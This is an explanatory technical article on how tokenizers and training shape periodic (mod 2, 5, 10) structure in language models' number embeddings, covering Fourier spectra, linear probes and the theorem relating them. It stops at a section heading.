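# How tokenization and position encodings shape periodic number representations in language models

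## Numbers as tokens and the meaning of a period

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. It receives the numeral 347 as text, just as it receives the word "table", and must learn whatever it represents about 347 from text. Researchers have found that part of the structure in the vectors trained models use for numbers repeats at regular steps as the numbers increase. Steps of 2, 5 and 10 stand out, so numbers that share a last digit, or are both even, get partly similar vectors. This repetition could come from the way software cuts numbers into pieces, how often each number occurs, the words and other numbers around it, the arithmetic in the training data, or the mechanism that marks each piece's position in a text. Telling these possible causes apart requires some knowledge of what a model does with a number and a precise definition of "repeats".

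### From a sum to vectors

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, cuts 347+231=578 into five tokens: 347, +, 231, = and 578. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen 3 gives every digit its own token and produces eleven.

Each token has an integer ID that selects one row from a table of vectors, as *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains. This row is the token embedding, the learned vector that represents the token before any layer processes it. The IDs don't represent the numbers' values. In Llama 3, the token for 9 has ID 24 and the token for 10 has ID 605, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026). The rows also start in no numerical order, since training begins from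 random vectors. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) asks how often the token 153 has to appear in training before a model learns how it differs from 154.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an updated vector, called the hidden state, at every token position. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current models, each layer can also mix in information from earlier tokens. The embedding of 347 is the same in every text, but the hidden state at the equals sign can depend on both 347 and 231. From the last hidden state at that position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the actual next token, 578, and adjusts all the parameters, including the embeddings, to make 578 slightly more probable. This happens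 at billions of positions, and in most of the texts where 347 occurs, it is a price or a page number rather than part of an addition problem.

Qwen 3, by contrast, has to predict the answer to the same sum one digit at a time, first 5, then 7, then 8. Its embedding table has rows for the ten digits but none for 347, so any representation of 347 as a whole has to form in the hidden states, at the position of the 7 or later. A study of embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999 therefore needs a model that has a single token for each of them. For longer numbers, or for models that split numbers into digits, researchers have to look at hidden states.

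### How tokenizers cut numbers

Most tokenizers first break text into chunks with a fixed rule, then divide each chunk into tokens using a learned vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to learn the vocabulary, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. No merge can cross a chunk boundary, so the chunking rule limits how many digits a token can hold. In the code of docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an open-source version of OpenAI's tokenizer library, GPT-2's rule puts a run of digits of any length into one chunk. The rule for GPT-4 and Llama 3 allows at most three digits per chunk, and Qwen's allows one.

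When a tokenizer doesn't limit the number of digits in a token, it splits numbers according to how often digit strings appear in its training text. GPT-2 splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1, so the first token counts thousands in the first number, hundreds in the second and tens in the third. Each year from 1930 to 2020 is common enough to have its own token, while some three-digit numbers are not. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find that 819 of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 are single tokens in GPT-2, and all 1,000 are in Llama 3. GPT-2 also allows a token to include the space before a number, so 347 at the start of a line and 347 after a space can be different tokens with different embeddings.

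A three-digit limit permits three-digit tokens but does not guarantee them. One tokenizer in *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, used GPT-4o's splitting rule, yet the only number tokens in its vocabulary were the ten single digits. Tokenizers also differ in the direction in which they group digits. GPT-4o's rule works from the left and divides 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, as *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) illustrates. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups from the right, into 1, 234 and 567, so that a three-digit token always covers a fixed group of places, such as ones to hundreds or thousands to hundred-thousands.

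The groups below come from docs.rs, Altıntaş and colleagues, and the Trinity report. The groupings for OLMo 2, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B come from *Benford's Curse* (2025), a study of digit bias in language models.

| Scheme | 1234567 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Learned merges, no digit limit | irregular pieces | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 123 / 456 / 7 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, gpt-oss (OpenAI's open models), Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 |
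| Up to three digits, from the right | 1 / 234 / 567 | Trinity Large |
| One digit | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Phi-3 |

Model families sometimes change how they tokenize numbers between versions. Meta went from single digits in Llama 2 to three-digit chunks in Llama 3, and Microsoft made the same change between Phi-3 and Phi-4, according to the classification in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026). A new version usually also has new training data and a longer training run, which is why Altıntaş and colleagues warn against inferring a tokenizer's effect by comparing released models. They instead trained fourteen models that differ only in the tokenizer.

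Models of 2026 also differ in how they tokenize numbers. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-focused model that uses one token per digit so that numbers don't fragment into arbitrary pieces. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer for Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean that also uses one token per digit. Olmo 3, by contrast, mainly uses three-digit groups, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026).

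The evidence on how Anthropic's Claude models tokenize numbers is indirect. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, lengthened a number one digit at a time and recorded the token counts that Anthropic's counting service returned for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after that, up to the fortieth. Desyatirikov interprets this as the tokenizer grouping digits in threes from the left. The group size looks fairly secure, though Anthropic describes the counts as estimates. The counts don't establish the direction, because grouping from the right would give the same number of tokens at every length.

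A result from Cacioli suggests that what a model represents about digits does not come only from these cuts. Cacioli measured distances between the hidden states of neighbouring numbers in six models and found that numbers on opposite sides of 10, or of 100, lie further apart than their sizes alone would predict. The extra distance at 10 appears in Gemma and Qwen, which encode 9 as one token and 10 as two, but also in Llama 3, which encodes each number as a single token. Llama 3 receives ID 605 for "10" and has no direct access to the two characters, so it presumably learned the difference from how people use these numbers in text.

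### Remainders and the last digit

Dividing 347 by 10 leaves a remainder of 7, since 347 = 34 × 10 + 7. This is written 347 mod 10 = 7. Numbers that leave the same remainder form a residue class. In base ten, the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so the class of 7 includes 7, 17, 27 and 347. Every tenth number belongs to this class, so the property "ends in 7" has period 10. In general, a feature of numbers has period T if it takes the same value at n and n + T for every n.

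The last digit also determines the remainders after division by 2 and 5, because both divide 10. A number that ends in 7 is odd and leaves 2 after division by 5. Those two remainders also determine the last digit (7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves 2 after division by 5), so periods 2 and 5 together carry the same information as period 10. The remainder after division by 3, however, depends on every digit (for 347, 3 + 4 + 7 = 14, which leaves 2), and the last digit alone gives no information about it.

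Remainders are useful in addition because the remainders of two numbers determine the remainder of their sum. The last digit of 347 + 231 has to be 7 + 1 = 8, whatever the other digits are. The same addition works on a circle where each number n is at an angle of 36° × n, so that ten steps make a full turn. Then 347 is at 252° and 231 is at 36°. The angles sum to 288°, the position of 578 and every other number that ends in 8.

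### The Fourier transform of a number table

The discrete Fourier transform detects repetition of this kind. Write v(n) for the embedding of the number n, put the embeddings of 0 to N − 1 in order of value, and compute for each whole number k from 0 to N − 1

F(k) = (1/√N) · Σ v(n) · exp(−2πi·kn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1.

The exponential goes around a circle k times as n runs from 0 to N − 1, so k is a frequency and N/k is the period. Its products with the embeddings add up if the embeddings rise and fall in step with it, and mostly cancel otherwise. The transform treats each embedding dimension separately, and the power at frequency k is the sum of the squared magnitudes over all dimensions. A Fourier spike is a peak in this power relative to the neighbouring frequencies.

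A one-dimensional case is small enough to work out by hand. Let the feature be 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and let n run from 0 to 7. Only n = 0, 2, 4 and 6 contribute to the sums.

| k | Period | Sum of the four terms | Power (squared sum ÷ 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 − i − 1 + i = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8/3 | 1 + i − 1 − i = 0 | 0 |
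| 4 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 |

Frequencies 5, 6 and 7 mirror 3, 2 and 1, as they do for any real-valued feature. The entry at k = 0 reflects only the feature's average, so researchers ignore it. This leaves one peak, at period 2.

A feature for a single last digit produces peaks at several periods. Suppose one dimension is 1 for numbers that end in 7 and 0 for all others, with n from 0 to 999. The hundred nonzero terms in the Fourier sum have the same phase at k = 100, which is period 10, so the power there is 100²/1000 = 10. They also have the same phase at k = 200, 300, 400 and 500, which gives equal peaks at periods 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. A peak at period 2 therefore does not prove that a model has a separate feature for even and odd numbers.

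The choice of N also affects the spectrum slightly. With N = 1,000 numbers, periods 2, 5 and 10 fall exactly on the frequencies k = 500, 200 and 100. Period 3 would fall at k = 333⅓, which is not an integer, so the power of a feature with that period spreads over nearby frequencies.

The method became well known through a task without decimal digits. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was one symbol. They took the Fourier transform of the embedding table along the number axis and found nearly all the power at six frequencies, five of which the rest of the network used significantly. The network had placed the numbers on circles and added them by rotation. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance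 to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. The periods were fractional values between about 2.2 and 8.1, such as 113/14. Since a network can develop periodic number vectors without decimal notation, the puzzle about language models is largely why they develop periods of 2, 5 and 10 in particular.

### Value, place and position

The word "period" can be confusing because three different quantities can repeat when a model processes a number. The first is the number's value, which the transform above runs over. The second is a digit's place within the number, such as ones, tens or hundreds. In long numerals, these three places repeat in every group of three digits, as in 1,234,567. The third is a token's position in the text, counted from the beginning. Transformers need a position encoding, a mechanism that marks where each token is, and several common ones use sines and cosines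 or rotations whose periods are measured in tokens.

Small edits to a sentence show how token position, numerical value and digit place differ. In a model with one token per digit, adding "Please" to the start of "Pay 347 now" shifts every existing token but doesn't change the number's value or its digits' places. Changing 347 to 357 raises the value by 10 without moving any tokens. Adding a zero to make 3470 moves the 7 from the ones place to the tens place, but its token position stays the same. The value also changes, since it depends partly on each digit's place.

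A period of ten can mean that a wave repeats every ten tokens or that a feature repeats every ten numbers, and the two are generally unrelated. An embedding table doesn't contain token positions, so the row for 347 is the same wherever it appears in a text. Peaks in the table's spectrum therefore correspond to periods in value, though a position encoding might have influenced training in a way that helped to produce them.

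Zhou and colleagues reported such peaks in several transformers in 2024. Fu and colleagues find them in GPT-2, gpt-oss, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in non-transformer models such as Mamba, and in GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. In all of these systems, the number embeddings peak at periods 2, 5 and 10.

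## A peak in the spectrum versus readable remainders

Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 suggest that a model represents parity and last digits, but they don't establish it. The last digit is readable only if the embeddings form ten groups that a simple rule can separate, called separable residue classes. The rule can then determine from the vector for 347 alone that the number ends in 7. Fu and colleagues show that a system can have a strong spike at period 10 without a readable last digit.

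### How to test whether a remainder is readable

Fu and colleagues trained their own models to compare the two properties. Most had about 300 million parameters, and they were trained on roughly 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. The models use the Llama 3 tokenizer, and the embedding of each number from 0 to 999 is a vector with 1,024 entries. The researchers kept the training text the same and changed the architecture or the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training.

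They then used a linear probe to test for remainders. For each remainder c from 0 to T − 1, the probe has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c. It assigns an embedding x to the remainder with the highest score w_c · x + b_c. The probe has to be tested on numbers absent from its training set, because a linear classifier can almost always separate all 1,000 numbers in 1,024 dimensions, even if their labels are random. The published scores appear to come from such a test, since several fall below chance, which would hardly happen on numbers used for the fit.

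Guessing succeeds half the time for T = 2 but only a tenth of the time for T = 10. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa is 0 at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. For last digits, an accuracy of 86.9% corresponds to a kappa of 85.4%.

### What the spectrum measures

Suppose N is a multiple of T, so that every residue class has N/T members. A feature that repeats exactly every T numbers can then have power only at k = 0, which corresponds to its average, and at the harmonics of period T, which are the frequencies k = N/T, 2N/T, …, (T − 1)N/T. For N = 1,000 and T = 10, the harmonics are 100, 200, …, 900. Φ_T denotes the total power at the harmonics.

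Next, let μ_r be the mean embedding of the numbers with remainder r, and μ the mean of all the embeddings. Two matrices from statistics describe how the classes lie in space:

S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ, summed over the remainders r

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (v(n) − μ_r)(v(n) − μ_r)ᵀ, summed over the numbers n, where r is the remainder of n

S_B, the between-class scatter, describes how far apart the class means are. S_W, the within-class scatter, describes how widely the numbers of a class spread around their own mean. The trace of each matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries and equals an average squared distance. Fu and colleagues prove that the spectrum determines the first of these distances:

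Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

The derivation starts from the Fourier sum. At the harmonic k = ℓN/T, the exponential becomes exp(−2πi·ℓn/T), which has the same value for all numbers in a residue class. Each class therefore contributes that value times (N/T) · μ_r, and the sum simplifies to

F(ℓN/T) = (√N/T) · Σ μ_r · exp(−2πi·ℓr/T), summed over r = 0, …, T − 1.

At these frequencies, the transform of all N embeddings is a rescaled transform of the T class means. Parseval's theorem relates the total power of a transform to the squared lengths of its inputs. Here it implies that the squared sums over r, added up from ℓ = 0 to T − 1, equal T · Σ|μ_r|². The ℓ = 0 term is T²|μ|². Subtracting it leaves T · Σ|μ_r − μ|², which is T² · Tr(S_B). Multiplying by the rescaling factor N/T² gives Φ_T = N · Tr(S_B).

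The feature that is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, with n from 0 to 7, has a power of 2 at period 2. Its class means are 1 and 0 and its overall mean is ½, so the squared distance from each class mean to the overall mean is ¼. Dividing the power by the number of values of n, which is 8, also gives ¼.

The total power at frequencies other than k = 0 and the harmonics equals N · Tr(S_W). The spectrum therefore shows what share of the embeddings' variance lies between the residue classes, but not whether the spread within the classes fills the gaps between their means.

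### When the power at a period is zero

According to part (i) of Fu and colleagues' Theorem 1, if Φ_T = 0, then S_B = 0 and no linear probe can classify remainders above chance. That S_B = 0 follows directly from the identity, since squared distances can average zero only if all the class means coincide. The conclusion about probes holds for those fitted by logistic regression, the usual method, but not for every linear rule.

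A small counterexample, not taken from the paper, shows the difference. Place the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 on a line at −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 at 1, 1 and −2. Both classes have mean 0, so the power at period 2 is zero. Yet the rule "below 0 means even" classifies four of the six numbers correctly.

Logistic regression would not find this rule. It minimizes a penalty for assigning low probability to the correct class, and that penalty is a convex function of the weights, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. When all weights and constants are zero, every remainder gets probability 1/T, and the gradient for w_c is (μ − μ_c)/T. If the class means coincide, this gradient is zero and the best fit treats all remainders as equally likely. In the example, the two misclassified numbers lie twice as far out as the other four, so their contribution to the gradient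 cancels that of the four correct ones. Part (i) needs this narrower wording, but the correction doesn't change the measurements, which come from fitted probes.

### A large spike with unreadable remainders

Part (ii) of the theorem concerns the opposite case. For any T of at least 2, there are embeddings with as much power Φ_T as one likes on which no linear classifier for the T remainders does better than 1/T + ε, however small ε is. The proof constructs them with one coordinate per number:

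v(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

Here ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For T = 5, the number 17 is 3 × 5 + 2, so its embedding is 2A + 3B.

With N = 25, each residue class contains every value of ⌊n/5⌋ from 0 to 4 once, so the B term shifts all five class means by 2B and leaves the distances between them unchanged. With A = 1, the class means lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 relative to the overall mean, which gives Tr(S_B) = 2 and Φ_5 = 50 for every B. Increasing B only spreads out the numbers within each class.

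| A | B | Power at k = 4, 5 and 6 | Tr(S_W) | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01, 18.1, 0.01 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1, 18.1, 0.5 | 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 5 | 26.9, 18.1, 13.3 | 50 | 36% |

With B = 0.1, the numbers with remainder 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, those with remainder 1 between 1 and 1.4, and so on. Four thresholds separate the classes perfectly.

With B = 1, each embedding is the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 4, so the 25 numbers share nine positions, 0 to 8. Numbers at the same position all have different remainders. A classifier gives one answer per position, so it can classify at most one number correctly at each. Its accuracy is therefore at most 9 of 25, or 36%, compared with 20% for guessing. The peak at period 5 is as high as before.

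With B = 5, v(n) equals n and the embedding is the number line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most five intervals, one for each remainder, but the remainders cycle through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 along it. The classifier gives the same answer throughout an interval, so it is right once in every complete cycle of five numbers. The partial cycles at the four boundaries can add one correct answer each, so the classifier can again get at most 5 + 4 = 9 right.

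The number line has no spike, however. Its power declines smoothly through k = 5, even though Φ_5 is still 50. The proof requires B > 4A, but the peak is visible only if B < 5A as well. Choosing A = B avoids this and gives the same limit. The N numbers then share N/T + T − 1 positions, so the best possible accuracy approaches 1/T as N grows, while the peak stays far above its neighbours.

This works only if both terms lie on one line. On their project page, Fu and colleagues explain the construction with A and B as vectors along independent axes. A probe could then read every remainder from the coordinate along A alone, however large B is. The power spectrum would be the same in both arrangements, because it sums power over all dimensions and the two terms have power at different frequencies. For A = B = 1, the same spectrum is therefore compatible with both 36% and 100% accuracy.

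### The direction of the spread

Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from 1936, captures the difference between these arrangements. It finds the direction w in which the class means lie furthest apart relative to the spread within the classes:

J = max (wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w), over all directions w

J is also the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B. It is 100, 1 and 0.04 for the three rows of the table. If A and B lie on separate axes, each class has no spread along A, so J is infinite.

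Fu and colleagues derive bounds that connect J with the spectrum:

Φ_T / (N · (T − 1) · λ_max) ≤ J ≤ Φ_T / (N · λ_min)

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest within-class variances along any direction, and their ratio, λ_max/λ_min, is the condition number of S_W. When the condition number is near 1, the numbers in a class scatter about equally in all directions, and the spectrum determines J to within a factor of T − 1. When it is in the thousands, J depends mostly on whether the class means differ along directions of low or high within-class variance, and the power spectrum contains no information about that.

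J describes a single direction, so it can't replace a probe when there are many classes. A direction that perfectly separated even from odd numbers would give a very large J for T = 10 but still leave five candidates for the last digit, which corresponds to a kappa of only 11%.

### Transformers, LSTMs and raw counts

The gap between spectral peaks and readable remainders also appears in trained models. Fu and colleagues compared a transformer, two recent recurrent architectures (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2), and an LSTM, an older recurrent network. They used two optimizers, the standard AdamW and the newer Muon. All the models developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The table gives kappa for the last digit.

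| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

Two older word-vector methods, word2vec and PPMI, reached 29.3% and 27.1% on the same text, again with clear spikes. The researchers also applied both tests to the raw counts, treating each number's frequency in the text as its one-dimensional "embedding". The counts have the same peaks but a kappa near zero. A probe on a single coordinate can only cut a line into intervals, as in the construction above.

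The LSTM has more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher discriminant is about a hundred times smaller, and its within-class scatter has a condition number of 8,569. A four-layer version did no better on the probe than the twelve-layer one, so too much depth doesn't explain the failure. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input directly to its output, lowered the condition number to 1,048 and raised kappa to 39% for last digits and 85% for parity. This fits the theory, although residual connections also change much else about how a network trains.

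The transformer trained with Muon scores 96.1% for T = 2, 63.5% for T = 5 and 85.4% for T = 10. The score is lower for T = 5 than for T = 10, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. A possible explanation is that a wave of period 10 helps to separate last digits but not the class means for T = 5. The wave has opposite values at 2 and 7, which both leave remainder 2 after division by 5, so it cancels in the mean of their class.

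### Remainders in pretrained models

In larger models trained on far more text, a probe can read a number's last digit almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on eight pretrained models, using all the numbers below 1,000 that are single tokens in each. The entries are kappa in percent.

| Model | Parameters | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
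| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.4 | −3.5 | 64.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.8 | −10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 99.9 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 100.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
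| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

Remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 depend on every digit, and the models differ most on these. DeepSeek-V3 reaches 84.4% for T = 7, where the other seven models are close to chance or below it. Its larger size may explain this, but its data and design also differ from those of the other models. For T = 3, Mamba-2.8B scores about twice as high as the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B, so size doesn't fully determine the ranking.

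The numbers with embeddings most similar to that of 347 are likely to be ones such as 346, 348, 337, 357 and 447. None of them leaves the same remainder as 347 when divided by 3, 7 or 9, so a probe that relies on similarity to known numbers would choose a wrong remainder more often than random guessing does. This probably explains the negative scores.

DeepSeek-V3 also shows that remainders can be readable without a prominent peak. The peaks in its spectrum are at periods 2, 5 and 10, yet a probe can read remainders after division by 7. Part (i) of the theorem rules this out only if the power at the harmonics is exactly zero. A weak component with period 7 is enough if the representations of numbers with the same remainder vary little in its direction.

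Conversely, a high probe score doesn't show that a property accounts for much of an embedding. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) makes this point about vision models. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly from a trained network and from a wide network with random weights. The variables accounted for only about 20% of the variance in the random network's features, but over 99% in the trained network's if training included a penalty on large weights. For number embeddings, the corresponding share is Φ_T divided by the total power outside k = 0, which the spectrum provides but the probe doesn't.

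Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take several tokens, by probing the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. Llama-3-8B scored 99.1% for T = 10, 92.1% for T = 1,000 and −0.5% for T = 7. The model doesn't need to combine tokens for T = 10, since the last token always contains the last digit. In Llama 3, the last token of a six-digit number also contains all three digits that determine the remainder after division by 1,000. The remainder after division by 7 depends on all the tokens, and the probe fails to recover it.

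### What earlier studies inferred from spectra

Papers published before this distinction was made often based claims about remainders on spectra. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL's embeddings for 0 to 520, and similar patterns in other pretrained models. They concluded that Fourier features are common in the embeddings of such models. The spectra support that conclusion, but they don't show that last digits are readable, because an LSTM and a list of token counts have similar peaks. The later probe score of 99.4% for GPT-2 XL is evidence that last digits are readable in that model.

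Interventions also support Zhou and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 XL adds. They trained the model further on addition, where it reached 99.74% accuracy. When they filtered components with periods of about 10 or less from the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, accuracy fell to 78.36%, and the wrong answers were mostly off by less than 6. When they filtered the same components from the feed-forward layers as well, accuracy fell to 27.08%. Removing the long-period components from the feed-forward layers instead produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. These results are good evidence that the model uses short-period components to determine the last digit. However, the filter removes all short periods together, so the results don't show how much periods 2, 5 and 10 each contribute.

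Nanda and colleagues called the periodic patterns in their modular-addition network only "suggestive evidence". They based their explanation on an analysis of the network's weights and on the effects of removing individual frequencies.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models, which was not true of random word pieces. Models trained on similar text could share these frequencies even if their residue classes were not equally readable. In the same study, probes trained to recover a number's exact value from hidden states were over 90% accurate on held-out numbers for most layers and models.

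Exact values can also be read from embeddings. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) fitted probes with built-in sine and cosine waves and one class for each number from 0 to 999. The probes identified held-out numbers with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models, and never succeeded on random vectors or shuffled embeddings. This is strong evidence of precise number representations, but identifying numbers is a different test from separating residue classes. On a plain number line, a linear classifier with 1,000 classes can identify every number x by giving each candidate c the score c · x − c²/2, which is highest when c equals x. On the same line, a linear classifier with ten classes for the last digit could reach only 10.9% accuracy.

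*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to testing remainders. The researchers gave a Llama model additions of numbers from 1 to 199 and took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For each period up to 150, they fitted one linear function to the sine of the sum's angle and another to the cosine. The fits were notably good at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, starting around layer 15. If both functions are accurate at period 10, they place the ten possible last digits at the corners of a regular decagon, so a linear classifier can separate each corner from the others.

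Kadlčík and colleagues found little of the usual wave pattern in the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, and their wave-based probe performed poorly on it. The model still made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions.

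## Periodic embeddings before arithmetic training

Zhou and colleagues concluded that language models acquire periodic number embeddings during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue general text. Saying that the embeddings become periodic before arithmetic training could mean that they do so before anyone fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on addition problems, before the model can do arithmetic, or even if the training text contains no arithmetic.

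Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Web pages include receipts, homework solutions and multiplication tables, so a model could learn to add during pretraining and develop periodic embeddings as a result. Arithmetic would then be the source of the embeddings, even though the model had them before any fine-tuning.

### Before fine-tuning on addition

Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, found early evidence of periodic number representations in a six-layer relative of GPT-2, without fine-tuning it. The model has single tokens for 0 to 361 when a space precedes the number. Teplica used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first ten directions all combined slow changes with a pattern that repeated every ten numbers, mostly as spikes at multiples of 10. One direction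 mainly alternated between even and odd numbers, and another had period 5. Inside the network, about a third of the neurons that mattered most for counting responded mainly to the last digit. Teplica suggested that the prominence of period 10 comes from the use of base ten in text.

The caption of Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2 XL spectrum describes the model as fine-tuned, which would mean it had already been trained on addition. The spectrum is therefore less direct evidence that periodic embeddings exist before arithmetic training. But Zhou and colleagues found similar peaks in other pretrained models, and none in the same network when they trained it on addition alone, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have created the peaks.

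Two pretrained models, GPT-J and Phi-2, were also tested without changing any parameters. Each prompt contained four solved additions followed by a new one. Of the wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. If the errors had nothing to do with the last digit, the share would be around 10%. In both models, the outputs of the later layers also had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

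The claim about fine-tuning is therefore well supported for most of the models researchers have examined. It does not hold for OLMo 2 32B, the exception Kadlčík and colleagues found, at least not as a clear wave pattern in the embeddings.

### The same network without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues compared the pretrained GPT-2 XL with the same architecture trained from random weights, using about 34,000 questions about sums of two numbers from 0 to 260, such as "What is the sum of 15 and 93?". They trained on 80% of the questions and tested on 10%. After fine-tuning, the pretrained model answered 99.74% of the 3,420 test questions correctly, missing about 9. The model trained from scratch reached 94.44%, missing about 190, although it went through the training questions 500 times instead of 50. Its answers were never off by more than 2. Neither its embeddings nor the outputs of its layers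 had peaks at short periods.

*Context Staircase* (2026), a study of how embeddings develop from small initial weights, suggests why a network would learn the sizes of numbers before their last digits. In its experiments, number embeddings trained on addition first lined up by size, and odd and even numbers separated only late in training. Early on, an embedding mainly reflects which answers tend to follow its token. In Zhou and colleagues' task, answers to questions containing 100 range from 100 to 360, and answers to those containing 101 range from 101 to 361. These ranges are almost the same, so neighbouring numbers get similar embeddings, while distant numbers get different ones.

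The distribution of answers for a given number contains almost no information about that number's last digit. Roughly half the answers are even for both 100 and 101, because the other number can be even or odd. The network can learn that parity matters only by learning how the two numbers together determine the answer. Modular addition is an extreme case, since every number has the same distribution of answers. In the *Context Staircase* experiments, the network learned nothing about modular addition at first.

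The late separation of odd and even numbers also limits what we can conclude from Zhou and colleagues' result. Training on addition alone can produce some periodic structure, and in Fu and colleagues' experiments with single-token sums the outcome varied with the optimizer and the random seed. The peaks were missing in one network trained on one dataset, which doesn't show that training on addition can't create them.

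### Transplanted embeddings

Every layer of GPT-2 XL was pretrained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues isolated the embeddings' effect using GPT-2 small. Trained from scratch on the same questions, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they copied in the pretrained token embeddings, kept them fixed and started all other weights at random, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds and learned much faster.

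The transplant is strong evidence that pretrained embeddings contain information that makes addition easier to learn. It is weaker evidence that the periods are responsible, because the researchers moved the whole table, which also represents the sizes of numbers and the words in the questions. GPT-2 normally uses the same table to score possible next tokens, so the transplant probably also gave the network well-organized vectors for scoring answers. Keeping the table fixed may have helped too, since the network could not fit the training questions by adjusting individual number vectors. The paper doesn't report two runs that would have separated these explanations, one with a fixed random table and one with the pretrained table after removing its short periods.

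A similar head start occurs outside language. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), a three-layer transformer learned to predict the output of a pseudorandom number generator. Its embeddings became usable first, and only then did the deeper layers change quickly. When the researchers started from a model trained on a smaller generator, the embeddings were usable almost immediately and the deeper layers could adapt right away. This is consistent with the faster learning that followed Zhou and colleagues' transplant, although here the researchers reused the whole model.

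### Which part of the embeddings helps

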